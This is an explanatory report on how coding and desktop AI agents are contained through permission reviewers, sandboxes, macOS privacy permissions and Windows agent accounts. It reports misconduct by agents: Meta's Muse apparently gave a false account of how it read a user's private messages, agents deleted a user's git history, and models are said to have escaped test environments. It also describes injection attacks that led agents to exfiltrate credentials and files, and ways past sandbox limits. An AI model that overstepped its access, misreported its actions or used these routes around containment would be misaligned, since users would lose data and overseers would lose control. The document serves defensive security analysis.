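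Michael and Roesner cite Claude Code's auto mode as another example, but Claude Code was not one of the five agents studied. Claude Code gives users more control than the chatbot did, because they can switch the reviewer off, read its rules and require a prompt for particular commands. But they have to know which commands to write rules for, and the reviewer's individual decisions remain mostly unexplained. Five agents from two companies can't represent the whole market, and the researchers could only observe the products from outside.

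The 21 proposals are researchers' attempts at something better. Michael and Roesner assessed them for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Every proposal addressed at least one, but none fully achieved all three. Several would work out the permissions for each task from the user's request, which could spare her most of the prompts. The proposals were weaker than the commercial agents at letting users change or withdraw a permission later, which only six clearly allowed.

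### What happens after approval

The reviewer compares an action with what the user asked for, which the operating system's file check can't do. But a command the reviewer allows still runs under Maya's account with all her permissions. The operating system treats the command the same way whether she approved it, the reviewer did, or nobody looked at it.

The reviewer also checks only the agent's own requests, not what other programs do once a command has started them. If Maya had been using auto mode on the evening of the Nx attack, the reviewer would probably have let the agent install the malicious version, because installing packages that a project already lists is normally allowed. The script inside the package would then have run as an ordinary process and copied her tokens without making any request that the reviewer could block. That script also started an agent in a mode that skips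 approvals. Having auto mode as her default would not have prevented this, because in Claude Code an option given at the start overrides the user's default mode.

Even a good reviewer leaves some risk over a long period. The first assistant in the earlier calculation averaged 7.3 harmful acts a year. A reviewer that missed 17% of them would leave about 1.2 a year, and one that missed 81% would leave about 5.9. Missing only 17% would be a great improvement, but some risk would remain. Anthropic accepts that its reviewer doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Limiting the damage from a wrong approval requires a restriction that still applies while the command runs, such as a sandbox.

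## Sandboxes for coding agents

A sandbox is a limit that the operating system enforces on which files and network addresses a process can reach. Inside a sandbox, an agent's commands still run under Maya's account and have her user number, but they can't do everything her account permits. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both include sandboxes, which work in much the same way but have different default settings.

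### One command, step by step

Suppose Maya has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and asks the agent to fix her failing test, and the agent decides to run `npm test`. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, Claude Code starts the command through a tool that limits what the command can do. On a Mac, the tool is Seatbelt, a part of macOS that checks what a process tries to do against a list of rules. On Linux, it is bubblewrap, a small program that gives a process its own view of the computer, in which most folders are read-only and there is no network connection.

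Any process that the command starts inherits the same limits. If the test runs a stranger's script, the script is in the sandbox too.

Suppose the script tries to delete Maya's photos. The ordinary file check would allow it because the script runs under her user number. But the sandbox lets a command write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders she has added, so the deletion fails.

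Claude Code runs a proxy, a program that passes on other programs' traffic, outside the sandbox, and sandboxed commands can reach the internet only through it. The proxy is necessary because bubblewrap cannot allow one website and block another, as *Sandlock* (2026) points out. When the test tries to download a library, the proxy checks the site's name against a list of allowed addresses. The list starts empty, so in manual mode the command waits while Claude Code asks Maya.

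| What the script tries | Maya's account | Sandbox with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the project's code | Allows it | Allows it |
| Deleting her photos | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Editing her shell start-up file | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Reading her SSH key | Allows it | Allows it |
| Sending the key to an unknown site | Allows it | Blocks it unless she approves the site |

The operating system can now treat the agent's commands differently from Maya's own, although both run under the same user ID. But it has no information about the task, so the limits are the same whether she asked for a repair or only for a summary of the code.

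### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If the sandbox limited only files, a command could still read Maya's SSH key and send it anywhere. If it limited only the network, a command could add a line to her shell startup file. The next terminal she opened would run that line outside the sandbox, with full network access.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. As in the Nx attack, the instructions reached the agent as if they came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the theft, either by keeping the credentials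 out of reach or by blocking the upload.

To keep sandboxed commands from loosening their own limits, Claude Code also blocks them from changing certain files inside the project, including Claude Code's settings and Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Codex makes the project's whole `.git` folder read-only. That would protect the saved history, which David_Alves reported losing to Antigravity. Under Claude Code's narrower rule, a command can still erase most of that history.

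### The defaults

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives Codex's defaults as of June 2026. The table compares them with Claude Code's in October.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No | Yes |
| Reading | Nearly the whole computer | No default limit documented |
| Writing | Project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds, except protected files | Project folder and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` |
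| Network | No addresses allowed at first | Off |
| If the user allows network access | Only the approved addresses | Any address, unless she also turns on Codex's proxy |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

Codex recommends an even stricter read-only mode for folders without version control. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, rates Codex's investment in sandboxing as substantial and Claude Code's as moderate.

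Claude Code's sandbox gives commands very broad read access by default. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists `.ssh` and `.aws` among the folders a sandboxed command can read. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, so Maya has to write her own.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow the permission rules instead. If Maya blocks `.ssh` in the sandbox settings alone, the file-reading tool can still open her keys. Hooks and local MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other services, also run outside the sandbox, with all her permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse problem in tests of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Access checks sit in individual tools, so the shell could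 make a change that the file tool had refused.

The sandbox can also be off when Maya thinks it is on. On Linux it needs bubblewrap and a second program that carries traffic to the proxy. If either is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Recent versions of Ubuntu stop bubblewrap from working until the user changes a security setting. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home folder, which should fail if the sandbox works. Another setting prevents Claude Code from starting without its sandbox.

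Even when the sandbox works, the agent may ask to rerun a failed command outside it. In manual mode Maya decides, and in auto mode the reviewer does. In bypass mode the command runs without a prompt, and the proxy also lets through addresses that aren't on the list, unless she has chosen stricter settings. An allow rule can also approve running a command outside the sandbox, for example if Maya once allowed every command that starts with `curl`, a common download program.

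Anthropic acknowledges the weakness in this design. A process with full permissions runs outside the sandbox and decides whether each command runs inside it, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get around the limits. Users can turn on strict mode, which removes the option to retry a command outside the sandbox. Codex also asks for approval when a command needs to leave its sandbox, and users can let an automatic reviewer decide instead.

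### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the sandbox and reported that, in internal use, it "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%." The announcement doesn't give the number of people, the kinds of work or the period of the comparison.

Prompts fall mainly because Claude Code stops asking about most commands inside the sandbox. This is a benefit if it leaves people with fewer, more important requests to read, since approval fatigue makes long runs of prompts nearly useless. But the figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining 16 percent more carefully, how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, or how many tasks it spoiled. It therefore doesn't support the word "safely". A drop in prompts isn't evidence of safety by itself, since bypass mode also removes nearly all of them.

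The comparison is also out of date for many users. In October 2025 people approved most commands by hand. Auto mode now makes most of those decisions for them, so turning on the sandbox would probably cut their prompts by far less than 84%.

### Independent tests of cost and benefit

The best independent evidence on how restrictions affect coding agents comes from Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*. They tested 12 models, each with a coding agent, on 89 programming and system tasks, running every task three times under each of three sets of permissions. The first gave the agent administrator rights with no restrictions, and the second gave it an ordinary user's rights. The third added a stricter block on gaining privileges, and let the agent write only to a few folders and reach only about 200 websites that programmers commonly use.

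Under the strictest limits, every model's task completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks were impossible under those limits, for example because they required something the rules forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

Most of that fall has little to do with sandboxes like Claude Code's. Success had already dropped to 66.9% when the agents lost their administrator rights, which an agent on Maya's computer normally doesn't have. The limits on files and the network, together with the extra privilege block, lowered it by only another 1.8 points. But on the 32 tasks where the usual solution no longer worked, the average cost rose from 1.75 times the original with an ordinary user's rights to 2.59 times with all the limits. In two tasks examined closely, nearly all the extra cost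 came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool that the agent couldn't download.

These figures may overstate how much the limits would hinder an agent whose user is at her own computer. In the test, the agents saw each limit only as an error, and nobody was there to approve a reasonable exception. When a command fails in Claude Code because an address is blocked, the result includes the address, and Maya can allow it. But the test didn't restrict reading, so it doesn't measure how much hiding a user's private files would hinder an agent.

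There is much less evidence on how much harm sandboxes prevent. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, planted hostile instructions in small programming tasks and checked whether secrets had leaked or protected files had changed. They observed no harm with a restrictive sandbox. But harmless tasks succeeded in only 6 of 8 runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because the sandbox blocked the uploads that some of them required. When a program outside the sandbox sent requests to an approved address, the uploads worked again, but secrets also leaked.

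The study tested one model, on tasks its authors wrote and in a sandbox they configured. No independent study appears to have measured how much harm Claude Code's or Codex's own sandbox prevents. The case for these sandboxes rests mostly on how they work. For example, a command that can't write to Maya's photos can't delete them. An experiment would help show how often users and agents step outside the sandbox in practice.

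### What a sandbox doesn't stop

#### Sending data to an approved address

By default, the proxy checks the name of the site but not the contents of an encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as `github.com` can let data leak out. The Nx malware uploaded its stolen secrets to GitHub, which many programmers would allow because they fetch code from it every day.

Anthropic had this problem in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine and sends traffic through a similar proxy. The proxy had to allow Anthropic's own address for the product to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the proxy let them through. Anthropic now assumes that allowing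 an address allows every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

Claude Code can also hide credentials from sandboxed commands. It gives a command a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real token only in requests to addresses the user has chosen. This keeps a malicious script from copying the token, but the script can still use it at those addresses. If Crane had allowed Railway's address for his token, the agent could have deleted the database anyway. The feature depends on an experimental setting. On a Mac, Claude Code can only block access to a credential file, so programs that need the file stop working.

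#### Running the code later

A sandbox limits the process that writes a file, but not what the file can do when someone later runs it outside the sandbox. Maya will eventually run the repaired program in her own terminal, where it has all her permissions. If the agent put something harmful in it, the sandbox has only delayed the damage. She can review the changes first, but that brings back the work of checking an agent's proposed actions.

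Exceptions can make this delay very short. Docker, for example, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so users have to run its commands outside it. The `docker compose` command takes its instructions from a file in the project. The agent can rewrite that file and then ask to run the command with Maya's full access.

#### Acting on mail and cloud accounts

A sandbox would not have protected Summer Yue's mail any better than her separate computer did, because the agent needed Gmail's address and a valid credential to do the job she gave it. If Maya connects her mail through a local MCP server, the requests don't pass through the sandbox at all.

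Finally, capable models have sometimes left test environments that were meant to hold them, as Anthropic reports of its own.

### Configuring access for each new need

The most common complaint about sandboxes is that ordinary tools stop working. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide lists many examples. Uploading code over SSH fails on a Mac even when the user has allowed the server's address, and most database programs can't connect because they ignore the proxy. A test that uses a database on Maya's computer may also fail, because the sandbox blocks direct connections to other local programs.

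Each fix takes time and may weaken the sandbox. On a Mac, Maya can let commands reach local programs, but this lets them reach every local program. On Linux, she has to run the test outside the sandbox, where its access to files and the network is unrestricted.

The software firm makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* shows the trade-off between restricting an agent and letting its tools work. It blocks reading anywhere in the home folder, then allows the folders of individual programming tools one by one, so a new tool may need another line. One entry appears to allow the current project, but according to Anthropic's documentation, in the settings file makandra uses it refers to Claude Code's own settings folder. The configuration also turns on strict mode but opens every Unix socket, a channel through which programs on one computer communicate. Anthropic warns that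 access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the whole machine. makandra presumably opened the sockets because some tool needed them, but doing so may leave a large hole in the sandbox.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 68 users of coding agents about sandboxes. Only 26 were using a sandbox, seven had stopped and 35 had never tried one. Of the 33 who had used one, eight complained about networking, eight about having to set up their tools again and seven about sharing files. But nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulty, and 60% of those who had never used a sandbox had never considered it. For this group, a sandbox that is on by default might matter more than one that is easier to configure.

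This was an informal survey of a technical group that Prasakis recruited through personal contacts, a university and a startup community, so it can't show how common sandboxes are. Some answers may also be wrong, because 26 respondents used Codex, whose sandbox is on by default, and some of them may not have known they were using one.

The developers mainly respond by settling predictable needs in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company does this for its own staff. The company adds known development folders to the sandbox, allows the network addresses it expects staff to need and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An automatic reviewer handles requests to go beyond those limits. This suits a company with administrators who can maintain the lists. Maya has to maintain them herself, and she may not know which addresses a tool uses until it fails.

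When Claude Code's auto mode and sandbox are both on, the agent can list the extra network addresses a command needs. The reviewer checks the list together with the command, and if it approves, the proxy opens those addresses to that command only, until it finishes. This is much closer to least privilege than a permanent list of allowed addresses, and Maya doesn't have to configure it. But it still depends on a reviewer that can misjudge what she wanted, and it covers only network addresses, so her files stay as readable as before.

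## macOS: privacy permissions given to applications

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex limit only the commands that those agents run. macOS also limits what programs may read, based on both the application and the user account it runs under. A photo editor that Maya opens on her Mac has her user number, but that alone doesn't let it read her messages.

*Why all this privacy protection?*, from the Eclectic Light Company, a website about the inner workings of Macs, explains that ordinary file permissions are too coarse to protect privacy. Apple therefore added a second check, called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which took its current form in 2018. The same site's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* points out that TCC can only reduce access, so no privacy setting can allow a request that the file permissions refuse.

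### Protected folders and Full Disk Access

TCC protects a fixed set of locations. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* lists Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) adds removable drives, other companies' cloud storage and Time Machine backups, but reports finding no complete official list. Similar rules cover the camera, microphone, contacts and calendars.

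When the photo editor tries to list the files in Maya's Documents folder, TCC first checks whether she has given that application access to the folder and verifies the application's digital signature. If she has never decided, macOS asks for her consent. Her answer normally stands until she changes it in the system settings.

Maya can't add folders to the protected set. Her `.ssh` folder isn't on any of these lists, and neither is a project folder directly inside her home folder, so an agent can read both without a consent request.

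The folder protection applies to reading but not to writing. The Eclectic Light Company tested this with a small app, which could save files in protected folders wherever the permission bits allowed it, though the site had earlier said that saving needed consent too. An agent might therefore be able to overwrite a document that it isn't allowed to read, if it knows the file's name. Deleting a whole folder usually requires listing its contents first, which TCC controls.

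Full Disk Access is a single permission that gives an application access to all the protected folders and much of the data belonging to other applications. This includes the Messages folder and Safari's history and cookies, according to Fileside (2024), which makes a file manager for the Mac. An application cannot give itself this permission, as Shivam notes, so the user has to turn it on in the settings.

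### An agent started from Terminal

A command-line tool has no window through which macOS could ask for consent. macOS instead follows the tool's "attribution chain" back to the application responsible for starting it, and applies that application's privacy permissions. For nearly everything Maya runs from Terminal, the Mac's standard program for typing commands, that application is Terminal.

Suppose Maya gave Terminal Full Disk Access two years ago because a backup script needed it. Today she starts a coding agent in Terminal and asks it to fix a failing test. The agent starts a shell, which runs a command, and macOS attributes that command to Terminal.

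| What the agent tries to read | Terminal has no privacy permissions | Terminal has Full Disk Access |
|---|---|---|
| A letter in Documents | macOS asks Maya | Allowed |
| Her message history | Refused | Allowed |
| Her Safari history | Refused | Allowed |
| A project folder outside the protected places | Allowed | Allowed |
| Her SSH key | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tom's private files | Refused by the permission bits | Refused by the permission bits |

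With Full Disk Access, the agent can read her messages without her seeing a permission request. Anything the agent starts can do the same, including a stranger's test script or an install script like the one in the Nx attack. The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving the permission on longer than necessary, because attackers also trick people into pasting malicious commands into Terminal.

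Turning the permission off helps, but it doesn't separate Maya from her agent. If the agent tries to read her Documents folder, macOS asks her to give Terminal access. If she agrees, every program she later starts from Terminal can also read the folder. macOS distinguishes Terminal from the photo editor, but not the agent's commands from those Maya types herself. An agent with its own Mac application is easier to distinguish from Maya because it has its own entry in the settings.

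### Giving permission by choosing a file

macOS doesn't show a consent request when Maya chooses a file through an application's Open command. A separate system process displays the list of files, and only she sees it. The application gets access to the file she picks. Dragging a file onto an application or double-clicking it works the same way. For someone using a mouse, this does roughly what the shell does in `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, where naming the files is also what gives access to them.

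Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006) at Hewlett-Packard developed this idea in *Polaris*, a system for Windows XP that ran each protected application in a restricted account with almost none of the user's permissions. When the user opened a file, Polaris put a copy where the application could reach it, then copied any changes back to the original. The applications needed no changes. A virus in a spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet but not the user's other files. DeWitt and Kuljis tested an early version with users the same year. Participants had trouble with the security decisions that remained, and they knowingly gave up protection to finish their work faster.

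*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the approach to devices such as the camera. An application could place a camera button in its window, but the operating system controlled the button, so the application could not fake a click. Pressing the button took a picture and gave the application permission to use the camera for that picture. The researchers built a prototype on ServiceOS, an experimental system from Microsoft. They also surveyed smartphone users, many of whom already expected applications to use the camera only in response to something the user did.

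On a Mac, an application can keep access to a protected folder for much longer than the user expects. Howard Oakley, quoted on Michael Tsai's blog (2026), found that choosing something in such a folder through the Open panel can give the application lasting access to the folder. The privacy settings may still show the application as blocked, or not list it at all. Withdrawing the access requires an obscure Terminal command and a restart.

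### When the agent chooses the files

Polaris and the Open panel both rely on the user knowing which file she wants. This can work well for some agent tasks. If Maya drags a contract onto an assistant and asks for a summary, dragging it identifies the one file the task needs.

But if Maya asks which of her contracts comes up for renewal first, the assistant has to look through many files. If she had to pick each one in a panel, she would be doing much of the search herself. She could choose a whole folder instead, but the assistant could then also read the medical letters stored beside the contracts, and any file in which a stranger had planted instructions.

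Search tools had this problem long before agents did. Nobody can express an intention for every file a search tool opens, so macOS asks for consent to the whole folder. That is reasonable for a program that only searches, but an agent can also edit the files it finds or mail them to someone. The consent request specifies an application and a folder but not a task, so if Maya agrees, the assistant keeps its access to the folder after the task ends.

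### The dispute over Muse and private messages

In autumn 2026, a journalist and Meta disagreed about whether a user had given an agent permission at all. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent with apps for iPhone and Mac, in the United States on 8 September. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, installed it on both devices.

Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* reports that Muse sent Aten an idea for an article on 19 September. The idea drew on a private text conversation with a podcast co-host about the new iPhone and Aten's decision to keep last year's model. It also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. Aten says he had declined to connect Messages to Muse.

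Aten asked Muse how it knew, and it answered that it had read the notifications on his Mac. He doubted that notifications could have supplied so much information. The Tom's Hardware article *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that he then found Muse had been syncing his Messages database up to row 187,462. He also said that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse did not appear in the list of applications that could have it.

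Meta replied on 30 September. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse. David Singleton, a Meta executive, described several separate steps that he said even a bug in the app could not bypass. He also said that Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

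Tests by outside developers support Meta on the technical point. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, added test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs without a sandbox. The app could not read the Messages database without Full Disk Access. He then tried to have the app control Terminal to read the database, which would have made Terminal a confused deputy, but macOS asked him to confirm first. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, tried to reproduce Aten's experience and concluded that if Muse did upload the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

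Aten may still have remembered his choice correctly. He reported that he had refused Messages, but that Muse's settings later showed it as enabled. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, found Aten's account confusing but thought a follow-up article implied that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again. If so, Muse could have copied his history while it had access and kept the copy. If Muse kept reading the database after he turned the permission off, the fault could lie in macOS. Centrum.cz suggests two other possible explanations, a misleading screen in the app and a misreading of the sync record, and says that only a forensic examination or a repeat of the incident could settle the matter.

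Aten could not have learned from the settings what Muse had read, since the Full Disk Access list shows only which applications have the permission now. Asking the agent did not help either, because by Meta's own account it gave a false answer. Even a user who wanted Muse to read her messages would have had to give it access to far more data, because macOS offered no permission for the Messages database alone.

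### Apple's announcement and the objection to it

On 2 October Apple told developers that users would in future be able to grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action". It said that some developers were using the permission in ways that could expose people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding, and that access to messages also affects the other people in the conversation. Apple expected the risks to grow as agents became more capable and autonomous.

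The announcement did not name Muse or Meta. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* noted that OpenClaw, Muse and another agent, Dots, often encourage users to turn the permission on. Apple gave no date for the new controls and did not describe them, so developers could not tell whether to expect a stronger warning or a ban on most uses.

Apple's statement that Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work worried people who rely on it for other things. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called the statement "nonsense". Only a handful of the applications with the permission on his own Mac were for backups. The rest included a launcher, a file-sorting tool, Apple's own image editor Pixelmator Pro and a football game. He accepted that agents pose a risk but feared that Apple would make the Mac less useful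 for everyone in order to contain them. Heer, who had given the permission to Terminal and a design program, shared the concern.

The football game supports Apple's case as much as Voorhees's. Launchers and file sorters may need wide access, but a game seems to have no need to read its player's mail. Many people have evidently granted the permission to programs that need only a small part of the access it gives, because macOS offered no option between access to a few ordinary folders and access to almost everything.

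### The new controls in macOS 27.3

Apple released the first version of the controls on 16 November, in the second beta (test version) of macOS 27.3. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), when a user adds an application to the list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the application to the protected folders she selects. To grant full access, she has to choose "Bypass System Protections", press a red button for each kind of data, turn on the access and enter her password. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that one of those buttons covers reading, changing, deleting and exporting all her data.

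An agent can also get data by operating other applications, without opening their files. Apple has split the permission for this in two, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). One permission is for accessibility, and the other, System & App Protection Override, lets one application control others. The user can limit the override to applications she picks or have macOS ask each time. An indicator in the menu bar shows when one application is controlling another. Some testers found the indicator annoying, especially for window managers they had approved long ago.

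The option to choose folders is the more important change, because it lets users grant less than full access. A warning screen alone would leave an approved agent with as much access as before. But applications still can't give macOS a list of the folders they need, so the user has to find out from the developer and select them by hand. Tsai, who develops Mac software, would also like a read-only option, which would let a program read files without being able to damage them. The system also doesn't always work properly, and Tsai still hears from customers whose applications never appear in the list after they add them.

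Permissions that users have already granted stay in force. On Maya's Mac, Terminal would keep the Full Disk Access she gave it two years ago. Any agent she started from Terminal would have that access too, and she would not see the new warnings.

The controls were still in beta at the start of December. Apple released the third beta on 30 November, according to Appleosophy's *Apple rolls out the third developer beta of iOS 27.3, and more* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that this beta removed some switches that testers had used to turn off the new protections. It also made granting access slightly easier by showing which applications had recently requested it. TecnoAndroid expects the final version in December.

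Viticci (2026) had feared that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access. In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, he suggests that the folder option could lead more people to try other companies' agents, because they could limit an agent they don't trust to a few folders. He expects experienced users to click through the warnings and give their agents access to everything.

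Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access, but it doesn't go through the same steps or appear in the Full Disk Access list. macOS 27.3 also lets it manage files and folders directly. Heer has some sympathy for complaints about this exemption. He doubts that Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but worries that rival agents will find it hard to compete. The user is also worse off, because the list of programs that can read all her data omits one of the agents on her Mac.

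### Protecting applications' data from one another

The main release of macOS 27, earlier in the year, had already tightened the rules for data that applications store for themselves. Many applications keep their files in a private folder called a container. Since macOS 15, users had seen a consent request when an application tried to open a container belonging to another developer's application. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that macOS 27 refuses access without a request, unless the user has allowed it in the settings. Applications from the same developer can still share data.

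This spares Maya a prompt that she might have approved without reading. However, a program may treat the refusal as a missing file. A backup tool may skip the data without telling her, and an agent may try to recreate data that still exists. Apple's stopgap for programs without an application identifier, including many command-line tools, is temporary Full Disk Access. The narrower rule may therefore lead some users to grant the broadest permission.

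Apple also extended the protection to selected applications that keep their data outside containers. A user quoted in Michael Tsai's blog post *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's data folder, but could still open the one next to it, which belonged to a password manager called MacPass. A list built into macOS determines which applications get the protection, and Apple can update it. Commenters complained that Firefox's folder contains files people are meant to edit by hand.

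The same user noticed that macOS 27 moved the database where TCC records users' decisions. The move prevents an attacker with Full Disk Access from changing a user's other privacy settings by editing that database, which was previously possible.

### A second account on the same Mac

Because macOS attributes a terminal agent's commands to Terminal, a careful user might give the agent its own account. In McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer*, the author tried this by installing OpenClaw on a Mac mini under a standard account without administrator rights, alongside a personal account. OpenClaw's own security audit found only that the firewall was off.

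The author then switched to the agent's account and was able to list the files in the personal home folder. Documents, downloads and files synchronised from OneDrive were all visible, although the separate account was supposed to hide them.

The author isn't sure why. Recent versions of macOS normally block other accounts from opening folders such as Documents, but the home folder itself may remain open to them, and folders created by cloud services don't always get the same protection. This is one person's machine, and an unusual OneDrive set-up may have caused the problem, so it doesn't show that Macs generally expose files in this way.

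Running `chmod 700` on the personal home folder fixed the problem. This sets the folder's nine permission bits to `rwx------`. On a folder, the execute bit controls whether an account can reach the contents. Without it, the agent's account could not reach any file in the home folder, whatever that file's own bits allowed.

Running the agent under a separate account let macOS distinguish it from Maya, which the system cannot do by user number when the agent runs under her account. But the file check then applied the personal folders' existing permissions, which allowed other accounts in. A user who wants the agent to work on a few of her files has to give its account access to those files and check that it cannot access the rest. Windows has begun to create accounts for agents itself, which could spare the user some of this work.

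## Windows: separate accounts and containers for agents

The owner of that Mac mini had to create the agent's account and repair the permissions by hand. Windows 11 can create an account for an agent, give the agent its own desktop and record its actions separately from the user's. No other mainstream desktop system does as much to treat an agent and its user as separate actors. Most of these features work only with agents whose developers have adopted them, and Microsoft is still building some of the others.

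### From agent accounts to execution containers

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced agent accounts and Copilot Actions, an agent that operates the user's applications by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling. Microsoft promised that such an agent would start with few permissions. Users could then share files with it as they would with relatives or colleagues who use the same computer. A month later, *Preparing for what's next* (2025) announced controls for company administrators. In December, users became able to choose separately for each agent whether it could access their files.

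Microsoft next introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a tool for developers, in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). Developers specify what an agent's code may access, and Windows enforces the limits. MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Noureen's *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (2026) reports that Microsoft promoted MXC to companies at a November conference as a framework for governing agents.

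| Date | What Microsoft announced | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Agent accounts and a separate workspace for agents | Coming soon to Windows Insiders, who test early versions |
| November 2025 | Controls for company administrators | Preview |
| December 2025 | Consent for each agent | Preview |
| June 2026 | MXC | Early preview |
| October 2026 | MXC | General release |

### Sorting invoices under a separate account

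Before Copilot Actions can sort a year of Maya's invoices into folders by supplier, an administrator must turn on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. The setting applies to everyone who uses the computer, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), so if Maya is the administrator and turns it on, it is on for Tom too.

Windows then creates a standard account for the agent, without administrator rights. The agent works in what Microsoft calls an agent workspace, which in the preview is a separate Windows session, much like the one a second person gets by signing in while Maya stays signed in. The agent has its own desktop and only a limited view of hers, so it can click through the invoices while she writes a letter. Because the agent's session resembles a second person's, a user who shuts down during a Copilot Actions conversation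 may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC," which Microsoft lists as a known issue.

The invoices are in Maya's Documents folder, which the agent's account can't open at first. When the agent requests the files, Windows prompts Maya for consent. If she agrees, the agent's account gets permission to read and change them, and she can see that permission in the folder's access control list, the record of who may use it. Windows then applies its ordinary file check to the agent's account.

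| Who tries to open an invoice | Account | Before Maya agrees | After Maya agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Maya's | Allowed | Allowed |
| Copilot Actions | Its own | Refused | Allowed |
| A second agent with an account | Its own | Refused | Refused |
| A coding agent started from a terminal | Maya's | Allowed | Allowed |

While the agent moves the invoices, Maya can follow its steps and take over at any time. Copilot Actions may also prompt her for approval before a sensitive step. Windows attributes the agent's actions to the agent's account, and Microsoft says company administrators can review them with the usual event log tools. If an invoice disappears overnight, the log can show whether Maya's account or the agent's removed it.

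Microsoft's principles call for a log of the agent's activities that would reveal any tampering, but the description of the preview doesn't mention one.

### What the agent gets by default

| Resource | Access for an agent account |
|---|---|
| Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos | Reading and changing, if the user agrees |
| The rest of the user's home folder | Limited, unless the user shares more |
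| Applications installed for all users | Yes |
| Folders open to every signed-in account, such as the public folders | Yes |
| Administrator rights | No |

In each agent's settings, Maya can set access to her six personal folders to "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow", but she can't choose a different setting for each folder. Before the December update, turning on the experimental features made the folders available to agents, and she could withhold them only by turning the features off.

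An agent can act through any application it can start, which includes Maya's accounting program if she installed it for all users. Microsoft suggests installing applications for particular users or agents instead. An application running under the agent's account normally lacks Maya's saved logins, though, so she may have to sign in again inside the workspace.

An agent account can use any folder open to all signed-in accounts without anyone's approval, which is easy to overlook. This can include a second drive, because Windows often lets every signed-in account change files on one. A separate account might therefore not have saved the contents of Tassos's D: drive.

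Maya's SSH keys, shell settings and browser data are better protected, because the agent's account can't open the parts of her home folder where they are normally stored. macOS lets any program she runs read her SSH keys, and so does Claude Code's sandbox by default.

### Process isolation and session isolation

MXC offers several kinds of container. With process isolation, the agent's commands stay in Maya's session, but Windows restricts what they can reach. With session isolation, they run under another account in another session, as Copilot Actions does.

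*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces both through the source code that Microsoft published in June. For process isolation, the agent's software gives MXC a policy that lists the command to run, the folders the command may read or change, and its access to the network, clipboard and screen. MXC creates an identity for the container, and Windows then starts the command in an AppContainer, an existing Windows mechanism that gives a program almost no access by default.

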